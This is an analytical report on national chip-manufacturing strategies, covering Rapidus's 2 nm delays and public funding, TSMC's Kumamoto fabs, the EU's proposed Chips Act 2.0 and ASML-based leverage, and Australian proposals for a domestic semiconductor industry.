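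In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Rapidus had still not made working SRAM cells, which it should have done by the summer to stay on schedule. Its engineers were also struggling to control dust in the cleanroom. Tom's Hardware points out that the report left unclear whether individual cells failed or only larger arrays. Rapidus replied that it was still working to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, but declined to discuss technical details, citing confidentiality (聯合新聞網's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*).

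The claim comes from anonymous sources, but Rapidus has published no SRAM results that would contradict it. A Nikkei report in December described the SRAM's performance as improving slowly, which suggests that some cells work but that SRAM is still holding the company back. Foundries normally begin trial production of customers' chips about a year before volume production, so Rapidus would need to be ready for trial production by about March 2027. It could still nominally meet its date, since nobody has defined how many chips count as mass production.

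### AI chips wait for a second design kit

In early December 2026, Rapidus said that some of its advanced chips would not enter mass production until at least fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2028. According to ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), which summarises Nikkei's reporting, the delayed products are high-performance AI chips. Production of simpler chips should still start in the second half of fiscal 2027.

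Rapidus is preparing two process design kits for the same 2 nm process: a standard kit for chips in products such as cars and robots, and a high-performance kit for more complex circuits, including AI processors. It released an early version for evaluation in December 2025 and had planned to finish both kits by March 2027. It now expects the standard kit in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028, according to IT之家's *消息称 Rapidus 高性能版本 2nm PDK 延后，相应芯片无法第一时间全面量产*.

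Rapidus attributes the delay to its potential customers, who keep raising their technical requirements as AI develops (UA.News' *Rapidus delays some advanced chip production until 2029*). It therefore decided to start with some chips instead of waiting for a design kit that suited everyone. That is reasonable, and TSMC also begins a new process with less demanding products. But a design kit has to predict how the foundry's transistors and memory cells will behave, and engineers can't do that reliably for SRAM that is still changing. Trouble with the process would also delay the high-performance kit, so both causes may be involved.

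The delay matters because Rapidus expects to make only small numbers of the standard chips, and its largest orders would probably be for AI chips. Most designs are final a year or more before production, so Rapidus may not make AI chips in volume before 2029 unless designers can do much of the work with early versions of the kit. By then TSMC should be making chips on A14, the generation after 2 nm. METI's *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) also lists an improved version of TSMC's 2 nm process for 2028. Rapidus would then be a second source for an older process, which may suit some customers but will earn less than the newest one.

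### Public money and private votes

Rapidus's eight founding companies invested only ¥7.3 billion, about $50 million. The company now expects to need ¥7 trillion in total, up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). The government has provided most of the money so far, largely through contracts that pay Rapidus to develop its process.

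| Public support for Rapidus | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contracts to March 2026 | about ¥1.7 trillion | approved | METI |
| Research contracts, fiscal 2026 | ¥631.5 billion | approved in April 2026 | METI |
| Shares | ¥250 billion | paid in February and June 2026 | METI |
| Research contracts, fiscal 2027 | about ¥300 billion | planned | METI |
| Guarantee on private loans | ¥550 billion | under consideration | ANSA |

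Without the guarantee, this comes to about ¥2.9 trillion, or $18 billion. The $15 billion that newspapers usually quote covers only the research contracts up to fiscal 2026.

Rapidus hopes to raise another ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and at least ¥2 trillion in private loans, partly with state guarantees, and to cover some of the rest from sales. In February 2026, 32 private investors, including Canon, Fujitsu and SoftBank, bought shares for ¥167.6 billion. That was more than the ¥130 billion METI had expected, but a sixth of what Rapidus wants from private shareholders. The company aims for a positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031, but both depend on the AI chips it has just delayed.

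The government has paid for about 60% of Rapidus's share capital. Its first ¥100 billion gave it 11.5% of the votes, but it also holds non-voting shares, so private shareholders keep more than 80% of the votes in normal times. A golden share lets the government veto major decisions that threaten economic security or the aims of its chip policy. If Rapidus is heading for insolvency, loses its leaders for a long period or commits fraud, and talks fail to fix the problem, the government can convert its non-voting shares and take more than two-thirds of the votes. These rules, which METI published in February 2026, give Japan clearer powers in an emergency than the United States has at Intel.

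Outside experts review the project's progress before METI releases each year's research money. They approved the ¥631.5 billion for fiscal 2026 in the spring, before the reported SRAM deadline. The next review will be a better test of whether the government would withhold money. Officials would find that hard because they have called Rapidus a national project that must succeed. One official told Reuters that the outcome would not be clear for ten years and that "no one will be able to take responsibility" for a failure.

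### Looking for customers

In April 2026, Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and discussing rough price estimates with about ten of them, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Most of the 60 are foreign, and many want chips for AI, other heavy computing or robots. Koike expected some of them to make announcements in the second half of the year. Tenstorrent, a Canadian designer of AI chips, had agreed in 2024 to use Rapidus. But in July 2026 Rapidus still had no customer committed to large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

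In October Rapidus announced partnerships with 17 companies, including Synopsys and the Indian firm Infosys, that will help customers design chips for its process. The partnerships make ordering easier, but the partners don't order chips. An unnamed executive at a potential customer explained the hesitation to Reuters: "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC." The small customers in Minamikawa's remaining 20% may risk less, because TSMC already gives them little capacity. But they also have less money for a 2 nm design, and Rapidus would need many of them to keep a fab busy.

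The government is also trying to create demand for Rapidus. GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026) reports that the government will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion to develop AI chips, which they will probably have made at Rapidus. METI describes Japan's shortage of chip designers as urgent. Without more designers, a national foundry would mostly make foreign companies' chips.

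### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC's Japanese venture, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), began with customers in place. TSMC owns most of it, and Sony, Toyota and the car parts maker Denso hold minority stakes. Sony makes image sensors nearby and buys the logic chips that go with them from TSMC, and Toyota and Denso need chips for cars. The first fab began volume production at the end of 2024.

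Japan subsidises JASM under a programme for chip factories that also supports memory fabs. Once METI has certified a company's plan, the company claims the money from a public agency, which pays after checking a report on the company's work. In return, companies must keep producing for at least ten years. METI (2025) lists maximum subsidies of ¥476 billion for JASM's first fab and ¥732 billion for its second, the latter about 40% of the investment planned at the time. The seven projects on the list, which include the American company Micron's DRAM fabs in Hiroshima, could receive about ¥2.2 trillion altogether, less than the roughly ¥2.6 trillion already awarded to Rapidus alone.

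JASM has changed its plans for both fabs. The first was meant to make 55,000 wafers a month at 12 to 28 nm. In October 2026, METI approved a new plan under which the fab will drop its 12 to 16 nm chips and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nm, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The second fab was to make 48,000 wafers a month at 6 to 12 nm from late 2027. It will now make 3 nm chips, starting in December 2028 with a first phase of only 6,000 wafers a month.

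TSMC said in February that it was switching to 3 nm because of demand for AI. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) mentions weak demand for car chips at TSMC's Japanese operations, which would explain why the older fab is shrinking. TSMC raised its planned investment in the second fab from $12.2 billion to $17 billion, according to The Japan News' *TMSC to Produce 3-Nanometer Semiconductors in Kumamoto Pref* (2026).

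Taiwan's government, which has to approve such investments, gave the new fab's capacity as 15,000 wafers a month (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). The higher number may include later phases. TSMC intends to expand if Japan pays more, and METI has asked for money in the 2027 budget. ITRI forecast that Japan would have 7% of the world's capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029, which looks optimistic given the small first phase and the delay at Rapidus.

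Even 6,000 wafers a month could yield about 1.4 million two-die AI processors a year. This assumes that each wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the size AI processors use and that two-thirds of them work, which gives 240,000 good dies a month. But TSMC will decide which customers get the wafers, and some may go to phone or car chips. AI processors would also need advanced packaging, which TSMC is expanding in Japan, according to *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026).

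### What Japan gets from each project

TSMC's Kumamoto site is a better source of chips than Rapidus. It has made chips for Japanese industry since 2024, and its 3 nm fab will use a process TSMC has run in volume for years. Rapidus has sold nothing from its fab and may make few AI chips before 2029.

Rapidus gives Japan more control, although the government's veto doesn't let ministers choose whose chips the fab makes first. In Kumamoto the government can rely only on its subsidy conditions and the influence of JASM's Japanese shareholders. TSMC's changes of plan show how little control these can give. Japan agreed to subsidise a large supply of 6 to 12 nm chips, but will instead get a small supply of 3 nm chips a year later. TSMC proposed the change, though METI accepted it willingly.

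Workers at JASM and Rapidus also learn different skills. CISTEC, a Japanese body that studies trade controls, counts 1,700 direct jobs at JASM. Those workers learn to run a modern fab to TSMC's standards, but not to develop new processes. Rapidus's staff of more than 1,000 are learning to develop a process, a rarer skill that would remain in Japan if the company failed. Many of them are near the end of their careers, however, so Rapidus also has to train their successors. According to The Japan News' *Mass Production of Rapidus Advanced Semiconductors From 2027* (2025), Higashi said the company was mainly hiring people who had worked in the industry in the 1980s.

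If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the older Kumamoto fab would probably help Japan most at first, because carmakers and sensor makers already use its chips. From 2029 the 3 nm fab could make some chips designed for TSMC's Taiwanese fabs with little change, since the fabs share TSMC's design kits, but it would lose much of its usual support from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. Rapidus would depend less on Taiwanese expertise, but it could be a backup only for companies that had already paid for a second design made with its kit.

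## Europe: a leading-edge factory, or leverage over those who have one

Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it produces few of those chips. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed helping to build a leading-edge fab in the EU. Several researchers think this would be a poor use of money. They favor what they call strategic indispensability, in which the EU relies on the parts of the supply chain it already controls, above all ASML's lithography machines, to make cutting off its chips too damaging for other countries.

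The Commission's plan is more like Rapidus than like TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto, because it starts from a government's wishes rather than from a company with a working process. But Rapidus soon had a site and a licence from IBM, while the European fab has no owner, site or process yet.

### What the first Chips Act achieved

The EU's first Chips Act took effect in September 2023. EU rules normally limit how far governments can subsidise companies, partly so that rich countries don't outbid poor ones. Alongside the Act, the Commission agreed to approve national subsidies for "first-of-a-kind" fabs, which make something that no other fab in the EU makes. The Act itself paid for research lines and design centres, and set up a procedure for dealing with shortages.

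National governments had to find most of the public money. *Chips on the menu*, a 2025 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports about €100 billion in public and private investment announced since 2022, with only €3.3 billion to come from the EU budget. The European Commission's 2026 draft of a second Chips Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, puts the amount committed to production facilities at more than €52 billion.

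The EU set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. According to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, the EU's share rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, and the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of 11.7% for 2030. The auditors called the target "essentially aspirational".

Because the market is growing fast, Europe would have to far more than double its output to double its share. The European Commission expects world chip sales to rise from about $700 billion in 2025 to $1.6 trillion in 2030. To go from 10% to 20%, Europe would have to increase its sales from $70 billion to $320 billion in five years. AI makes this harder, because European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) forecasts that AI-related chips will account for more than 70% of the market by 2030. If Europe made none of them, it would need two-thirds of all other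 chip sales to reach 20%.

A target that far out of reach is a poor test of whether governments spent the money well. Two projects in eastern Germany are better evidence.

Intel planned two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg for €30 billion, and the German government promised to pay about a third. InfoCom's *Η Ε.Ε. ετοιμάζει νέο πλαίσιο για τη βιομηχανία των chips* (2026) calls it the largest project the Act was to support. Intel suspended the project in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025, along with a plant in Poland. More public money would probably not have saved it, because the subsidy was already generous and Intel had too few outside customers to fill new fabs, in Germany as in Ohio. Germany later moved €3 billion of its chip funding to roads and bridges.

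The other project, in Dresden, is going ahead. TSMC owns 70% of it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP, three European companies that need chips for cars and industry, own 10% each. Germany is paying about half of the €10 billion cost. Production is due to start in 2027, and the fab is to make up to 40,000 wafers a month using 12 to 28 nm processes, which are too old for current AI processors. It is much like TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, with future customers among the shareholders.

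Europe's subsidies have therefore worked best for the kinds of chip its companies already buy. The European Commission more or less concedes this in its evaluation of the first Act, where it praises the research lines but finds that European sovereignty in chips "has not yet materially improved".

Slow approvals have also been a problem. Ephos, an Italian chip start-up, waited two years for approval of a €41.5 million grant, according to InfoCom. However, faster approvals would not have solved Intel's lack of customers.

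### The proposed fab

The Commission published its proposal for a second Act, the Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It starts from the finding that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm. The 10% figure covers revenue from design, equipment and materials as well as fabs. It counts only companies headquartered in the EU, so it leaves out Intel's fab at Leixlip in Ireland, which has made 4 nm-class chips with EUV machines since 2023. Europe therefore already has some advanced production, but an American company owns it and uses it largely for its own processors.

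The Commission preferred to choose "strategic projects" and help pay for them from the EU budget. It had also considered a milder policy of improving conditions for business and waiting for foreign chipmakers to come. Under Article 19 of the draft, an "open foundry" for advanced chips would have the highest priority. It would be the EU's first plant to combine leading-edge production with chiplets (small dies that work together as one chip) and 3D packaging, which stacks dies. It could occupy one site or several, and pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

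Including the packaging is sensible, since the wafers would otherwise have to go abroad for it. The schedule is less encouraging. Rapidus expects at least two years between its first working transistors and mass production. A similar gap would put European volume production in 2032 at the earliest, about four years after TSMC plans to start A14 production.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) estimate how much public and private money the main projects would cost.

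| Priority project | Estimated investment |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab with advanced packaging | €20–40 billion |
| Growth of fabless designers, to accompany the fab | €3–4 billion |
| Memory fab | €15–30 billion |
| Leading-edge chip design | €8–12 billion |
| Total | €46–86 billion |

The Commission doesn't say which process node the fab would use. According to Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*, an earlier draft seen by Bloomberg described a 3 nm fab costing €30 billion and estimated that the EU would need €120 billion in total chip investment by 2035. If governments paid 40% of the fab's cost, roughly the share Japan offered for TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, they would spend €12 billion.

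None of that money is available yet. The European Commission asks for only €70 million in operating funds over seven years, all for an online platform where companies would share information about chip supplies. It plans to request money for the fab later, from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and Parliament are still negotiating. The first step would be an informal call for companies to express interest.

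The Commission's own review board, which checks the quality of its proposals, rejected the supporting analysis in January 2026. Among other things, the board wanted to know how much independence the EU was seeking for each type of chip and what the whole programme would cost. It accepted a revised version in March but still thought the Commission had not properly examined the risk of spending money inefficiently, which is a serious gap for a fab of this size.

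No European company runs a leading-edge process, so the fab would need a foreign partner. According to Income Magazine, the draft excludes companies from outside the EU from strategic projects. The published text reserves these projects for "domestic" companies, but defines "domestic" to include companies from any country that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have signed it, and China has not. A European subsidiary of TSMC, Samsung or Intel could therefore probably take part.

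To receive the full benefits of the status, a company would also have to assure the Commission that another country's emergency orders would not stop it from supplying Europe. An American company might find this difficult, because the US government can order companies to put its own needs first.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a text before the proposal becomes law. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) records that the proposal has gone to Parliament's industry committee. The EPP Group, the largest political group in Parliament, has organised a hearing with companies and officials, which it announced in *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future* (2026). According to Alliancy, nobody has set a date for the law to take effect.

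### Public buyers and emergency orders

The Commission accepts that the first Act did too little to create demand. Under the draft of the new one, public bodies that buy equipment for critical services such as energy, transport and health could ask bidders where their chips come from and favour bidders with at least one "domestic" supplier. But these criteria must be "ancillary and non-decisive", so a public buyer could not choose a bid mainly because it contained European chips.

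If a supply risk persisted, the Commission could require buyers of particular equipment to ask for the information. A buyer could still decline if taking the information into account would be disproportionately expensive, which it could presume when costs differed by more than 25%. These rules might decide a close contest between suppliers of power chips, but they are too weak to generate enough orders to fill a leading-edge fab.

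In industries that the Commission judges to be at particular risk, the draft would also let it require companies that ignored its advice to hold stocks of certain chips or buy from a second supplier. That could affect carmakers, whose orders are far larger than those of most public bodies.

The emergency powers are largely the same as those in the first Act. If a severe shortage threatened critical services, the Council could declare a crisis lasting up to 12 months. This would require a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 governments representing 65% of the population. The Commission could then demand information from chip companies and buy chips on behalf of several governments. It could also make subsidised fabs fill urgent orders first, at a fair price, even if that broke contracts with other customers.

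The draft forbids the Commission to order chips that a company is unable to make. In a crisis, the Commission could use these powers to get car chips from Dresden, but it could not get AI processors from anywhere in the EU until somebody builds a fab that makes them. This supports the Commission's project, because a subsidised fab in Europe would be subject to these orders, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and Arizona would not.

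### Who would design the chips

Jan-Peter Kleinhans, then at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called Interface), argued against a European 2 nm fab in 2021, when the Commission first floated the idea. Europe's large chip companies mostly supply carmakers and industry, and had little use for a 2 nm process. The companies that needed one were fabless designers, and hardly any of the big ones were European. A European fab would have to win orders from American companies that TSMC already served well. Kleinhans wanted Europe to build up chip design first.

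His argument has held up, since American companies still dominate fabless design. Krupp, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe*, put Europe's share of the value added worldwide at 10% in chip design and 8% in fabrication. Europe does much better in equipment, with 40%, and in the analogue chips, power chips and sensors that its carmakers and factories need.

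European data centres now have a large demand for AI processors, which they did not have in 2021. The Commission hopes that demand from new data centres will support the fab, including from its planned AI gigafactories, which are large public-private computing centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. If the fab made 20,000 wafers a month, it could produce 400,000 processors a month, using the earlier Kumamoto assumptions of 40 good dies per wafer and two dies per processor. That would supply one gigafactory in about a week, and ten in two and a half months. A smaller fab would need fewer orders to run at full capacity, but each wafer would cost more.

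The processors would also need a designer willing to use the fab. Nvidia could supply the gigafactories from Taiwan or Arizona without paying for a second design, and European designers are too small to replace it soon. Krupp and colleagues put the cost of a production-ready design at about $5 million for a 130 nm chip and $725 million for a 2 nm chip. At the 2 nm price, the Commission's €8–12 billion design programme would pay for between ten and twenty designs, even if it spent nothing on training or software.

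Europe is also short of chip designers. Krupp and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which European microelectronics companies said designers were the hardest staff to find. Students can start writing useful software with a laptop, but to design a chip they first have to learn difficult tools and set them up for a particular process. For the newest processes, foundries may refuse to give a university a design kit until it has completed chips on several older nodes, and some kits have to stay on isolated computer systems. Export rules can also exclude students because of their nationality. The free design kits that avoid these problems cover only old processes, such as 130 and 180 nm.

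The first Chips Act called for a shared online design platform to give start-ups software, design kits and expert support. In May 2026, nearly three years after the Act took effect, the Commission was still negotiating with the main software suppliers, most of which are American. It expected the first full-scale services by the end of the year.

Europe may have a better chance with chips that run trained AI models inside cars, cameras and machines. These chips must be cheap and use little power, but they don't always need the newest process. Axelera, a Dutch start-up, made its first AI chip at 12 nm, within the range Dresden will offer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends concentrating public support on this kind of design. Such support would help European industry, but it would bring few orders to a leading-edge fab and would not replace the Nvidia processors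 in data centres.

### imec's pilot line

The Commission's hope of a European process depends largely on imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium. Chipmakers from around the world pay imec to research problems they all expect to face in several years, and send engineers to work there. Imec is building a pilot line for chips more advanced than 2 nm, with about €2.5 billion from the EU, governments and companies including ASML. This is the largest of the five pilot lines under the first Chips Act. The others are for packaging, photonics (chips that carry data as light), power chips and a low-energy process for cars and connected devices.

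On a line like this, engineers can build new kinds of transistor on full-size wafers and test new machines and materials. They can also write early design kits that let designers work out what a future process might do for their products. This gives European start-ups and universities some access to technology that commercial foundries reserve for their largest customers.

But a research line makes too few wafers for engineers to find and remove the rare faults that ruin chips in mass production. Rapidus's trouble with the process it licensed from IBM shows how much work remains after the research stage. A European fab that started from imec's research would face similar work, unless TSMC, Samsung or Intel contributed a process already in production.

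Those three companies also work with imec, and they can use its results in their own fabs much sooner than a European newcomer could. The Commission sees this as a failure to turn European research into European products, but those who favour leverage see it as an advantage because it gives foreign chipmakers a reason to care about what happens in Leuven.

### How the leverage would work

The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* makes the fullest case for strategic indispensability. The think tank argues that Europe can't win a subsidy race against the United States and China. Drawing on estimates by ASML, it puts the cost of reaching the 20% target at more than €250 billion, and Europe would still depend on others for other steps. It also argues that the first Act responded to accidental disruptions such as the pandemic,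 while Europe now faces governments that restrict chip exports on purpose.

In principle, Europe can deter a government from restricting exports if that government needs something from Europe. The think tank recommends that the EU identify exactly where foreign chipmakers depend on European suppliers, and protect those suppliers with fast permits and state aid. It also recommends that the EU support technologies that might become chokepoints later, such as photonics and hybrid bonding, a precise way of joining stacked dies in which the Dutch company Besi is strong.

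How much damage the EU could do, and how fast, depends on what it withholds. If ASML stopped delivering new EUV machines, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the HBM makers could keep running the ones they have but could not expand. TSMC expects to need most of a year between moving equipment into its second Arizona fab and starting volume production, so the world's chip output might not be affected for about a year.

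Stopping maintenance would hurt much sooner. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets every second. This wears out parts and dirties the mirrors, so ASML's customers need a steady supply of replacement parts and expert help. Without them, production would probably begin to fall within weeks or months, depending on how many spare parts each fab had stocked.

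Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, sells them to ASML, not to chipmakers. Withholding the mirrors would stop ASML from building new machines, but the EU could keep machines from chipmakers more simply by stopping ASML's exports. Withholding imec's research would take longer to affect chipmakers than either measure, because they would lose help with processes they plan to introduce years later. They could also move some of the work to their own laboratories.

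### Why the threat might not be believed

The Centre for Future Generations itself calls an ASML cutoff a measure of last resort, which Europe could not credibly threaten in most trade disputes. First, it would damage Europe. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, nearly all of them outside the EU. That year, according to Alliancy, the EU used about €55 billion worth of chips and imported €43 billion (78%) of them. A full cutoff would sacrifice most of ASML's sales and endanger the production of many of those imports to protect the smaller part that another country had restricted.

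Withholding ASML's machines might also hurt countries that had done nothing to Europe. If the United States stopped Nvidia from selling AI processors to Europe, and Europe responded by blocking ASML's exports, it would hurt TSMC and the South Korean memory makers as much as any American company. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly, since ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

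It is also unclear who in Europe would decide. The Dutch government, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports, so another country can put pressure on The Hague alone. The EU has a general law against economic coercion, but using it can take nearly a year. The think tank cites a workshop at which staff from ten European chip companies and research institutes rated the present system 2.8 out of 10 and a single EU system 6.4. The sample is small, but the result is somewhat surprising, because the companies would bear the cost of export controls and might be expected to resist giving Brussels more power.

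To make the threat more believable, the think tank proposes smaller measures. The EU could exclude a country's companies from research programmes, restrict patent licences, or hold back chemicals and components. Withholding maintenance of ASML's machines would be among the most severe steps. Governments could also agree in advance on what would trigger these measures, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and create a fund to compensate European companies for lost sales. These are sensible ideas, but the smaller measures are more believable mainly because they would do less harm. Some would do almost none, such as holding back photoresists, because Japanese firms dominate the supply of the most advanced ones.

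Recent events give the theory only modest support. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports to most of the world but exempted ten EU countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium, where ASML, Zeiss and imec are based. The other 17 faced limits until the Trump administration dropped the plan. European chokepoints may have helped the countries that host them, but they did not protect the EU as a whole. Spain and Ireland were also exempted, without having a comparable chokepoint.

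China was not deterred either. In autumn 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of simple, cheap chips. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so it had less left to threaten.

Both think tanks recommend Japan as a model. ECFR describes how a Japanese state fund bought JSR, a leading photoresist maker, in 2024 to keep it under Japanese ownership. But Japan is also spending trillions of yen on Rapidus and on TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. It wants control of key suppliers in addition to factories at home, so it is a weak precedent for choosing one over the other.

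The Commission has moved in the same direction. Its draft repeatedly names "indispensability" as a goal and allows chip equipment and materials to qualify for support. But it contains no plan for retaliation. Its emergency powers deal with sharing out chips in a shortage and offer no way to pressure whoever caused it.

### Bargaining without threats

Europe could make better use of its position by asking for something in return when it cooperates. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China largely at American request, although China provided about 30% of ASML's revenue in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the EU decide on such restrictions jointly and ask for guaranteed chip supplies in exchange. Europe would lose nothing by proposing such a deal, and it could do so through Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, which it has signed.

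This kind of bargaining might even work if war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. Threatening TSMC would be pointless, because it would have no chips to send. But Intel, Samsung and TSMC's foreign fabs would want to expand as fast as possible, and would compete for the few dozen EUV machines that ASML can build in a year. The EU could ask for a share of the new output in return for early delivery. It would still have to wait about a year for the first extra chips, and might have to outbid the American government for them.

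A European fab would be better in such a crisis if it were already running and had suitable designs. That is unlikely before 2032 and depends on finding a foreign partner and large customers. The Commission could limit its risk by asking for signed orders before committing money to construction, as Samsung in effect did when it held back equipment in Texas until Tesla placed an order. Spending on chip design can start sooner and would be useful even if nobody built the fab. A bargaining position costs far less than a fab or a design programme, but the EU would need to settle in advance whether the Dutch government or the Council decides where ASML's machines go.

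## Australia and New Zealand: design, research and older chips

Australia and New Zealand have no leading-edge fab and no supplier as hard to replace as ASML. Australians who want a chip industry have mostly proposed starting with older or more specialised chips, which a newcomer can make with cheaper equipment and no EUV machines. Critics doubt that a small, remote country could sell enough of them.

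Singapore is the best evidence that a small economy can do well without making the most advanced chips. It accounts for about 10% of the world's chip output and 20% of its chip equipment production, according to The Business Times' *How Singapore can become the ‘Switzerland of chips’*. The Straits Times' *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry* (2026) reports 25 fabs and more than 35,000 jobs, and puts the industry's share of the economy at close to 6%. An American company opened the first plant, for packaging and testing, in 1968, but Singapore did not get a fab until 1984. Foreign companies led both stages. An Australian government copying this approach would start more than fifty years later and have Singapore as a competitor.

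### The "moonshot" proposals

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published the best-known Australian plan in September 2022 and called it a "moonshot". In it, Alex Capri, a trade researcher, and Robert Clark, a former head of Australia's defence science agency, argued that Australia depends almost entirely on foreign chips and that the pandemic had shown how easily the supply could fail. *Australia's semiconductor moonshot* (2022), their summary in The Strategist, proposes A$1.5 billion (about US$1 billion) in grants, subsidies and tax offsets, which they expected to generate about A$5 billion of manufacturing activity.

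The plan begins with the Australian National Fabrication Facility (ANFF), a network of laboratories where researchers and companies can make very small devices. ANFF's *Landing Australia's semiconductor national moonshot* lists 21 sites, more than 500 pieces of equipment and 130 experts. The laboratories can make a new device, but not in commercial quantities. Capri and Clark wanted to spend another A$400 million on the network, doubling what it had received since it began, and turn some of the laboratories into pilot lines where engineers would work on volume and yield.

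A foreign chipmaker could then build a foundry next to one of these lines and recruit people who had trained there. Capri and Clark estimated that a commercial foundry would cost about A$2 billion. They wanted to start with compound semiconductors, add silicon chips at mature nodes, and move towards the leading edge only in the long term.

A compound semiconductor combines two or more elements, whereas ordinary chips use silicon. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride can withstand higher voltages than silicon, so they waste less energy in electric cars, chargers and power supplies. Gallium nitride also amplifies strong radio signals, which makes it useful for radar and 5G masts. Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide emit light efficiently, unlike silicon, so manufacturers use them for lasers in fibre-optic links. Most of these devices have larger features than a modern processor, and fabs can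 make them on small wafers with older lithography machines. Much of the difficulty is in growing crystals with few defects.

In ASPI's 2023 sequel, Capri, Clark and the analyst Bronte Munro turned to finding the workers. They warned that by 2030 the world's chip industry would need at least a million more skilled workers than in 2021, so Australia would be competing for them with countries that already had fabs. They also settled on 90 to 130 nm for the silicon foundry. Chips from these nodes are still in demand for weapons, cars, household goods and medical devices, according to The Strategist's *Securing the talent for Australia’s semiconductor-manufacturing moonshot*.

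The three authors recommended a national chip strategy to show foreign companies that the government was serious. @AuManufacturing's *New report looks at skills needed for Australian semiconductor moonshot* lists other recommendations, including a fund for science teaching in schools, joint training with allies and visas for foreign specialists. Their model was a partnership in Indiana between Purdue University and the American foundry SkyWater. Without the pilot lines, Australia would be training engineers for a foundry that did not yet exist, and many would leave to find work.

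### Scale, customers and China

Marina Zhang, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney's Australia-China Relations Institute, answered the first ASPI report within a month. In *A ‘moonshot’ strategy of manufacturing* (2022), she pointed out that the United States was spending US$53 billion and would still struggle with high costs and a shortage of skilled workers. Australia was offering far less and had almost no industry to build on. She also argued that money would not be enough, because engineers need years to learn precise manufacturing and chipmakers need even longer to win customers from established suppliers.

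The Australian plan was small compared with a new fab in Singapore, even for older kinds of chip. The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs* reports that Vanguard of Taiwan and NXP of the Netherlands spent US$7.8 billion on the plant, which is to make 44,000 wafers a month by 2029. The Australian plan's entire A$5 billion is about US$3.5 billion, less than half as much. At the same cost per wafer of monthly capacity, a A$2 billion foundry would make about 8,000 wafers a month. It could save money by using smaller wafers and second-hand machines, but it would have to spread its fixed costs over fewer wafers.

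The proposed subsidy also looks low. If the A$5 billion were all investment and included the public money, Australian governments would pay 30% of the cost. Japan offered TSMC about 40% for its second Kumamoto fab, and Germany is paying about half for the Dresden fab. Australia would have to persuade a foreign chipmaker to accept less help in a country with fewer suppliers.

Capri answered that older chips have low barriers to entry and growing markets. In The Strategist's *The time is right for an Australian semiconductor moonshot* (2023), he also argued that American export controls and subsidies were making allied chip companies invest in each other's countries, which would create openings for Australia. His examples included Intel's planned US$85 billion of investment in Europe and TSMC's talks about a German fab. Intel has since cancelled its German and Polish plants. TSMC went ahead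 in Dresden, but with European chip companies as partners. Australia has no comparable chip companies, and it stopped making cars in 2017.

Finding customers is therefore the most serious problem for the plan. The head of an industry bureau in New South Wales wrote in InnovationAus' *Semiconductor expertise is a key economic building block* that Australian chip start-ups have "no logical local acquirers" for their products. A foundry would have to export most of what it made. Zhang expected China's share of this part of the market to grow quickly, so the foundry might also face Chinese competitors with much larger fabs.

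Munro and Zhang disagree about whether Australia's ties with China help or hurt. Munro argues in *Why Australia's Semiconductor Moonshot Matters* (The National Interest) that Australia can side with the United States more easily than South Korea or Taiwan, because it has no chip sales in China to lose. Zhang replies, in effect, that Australia has plenty of other trade with China to lose, and that Washington would give it only a marginal role in return. Both are right about the trade, but a small foundry making car and radio chips seems unlikely to provoke China much, since it would take few sales from Chinese companies. Australia would run a greater risk by joining American restrictions on China, which it could do whether or not it builds a foundry.

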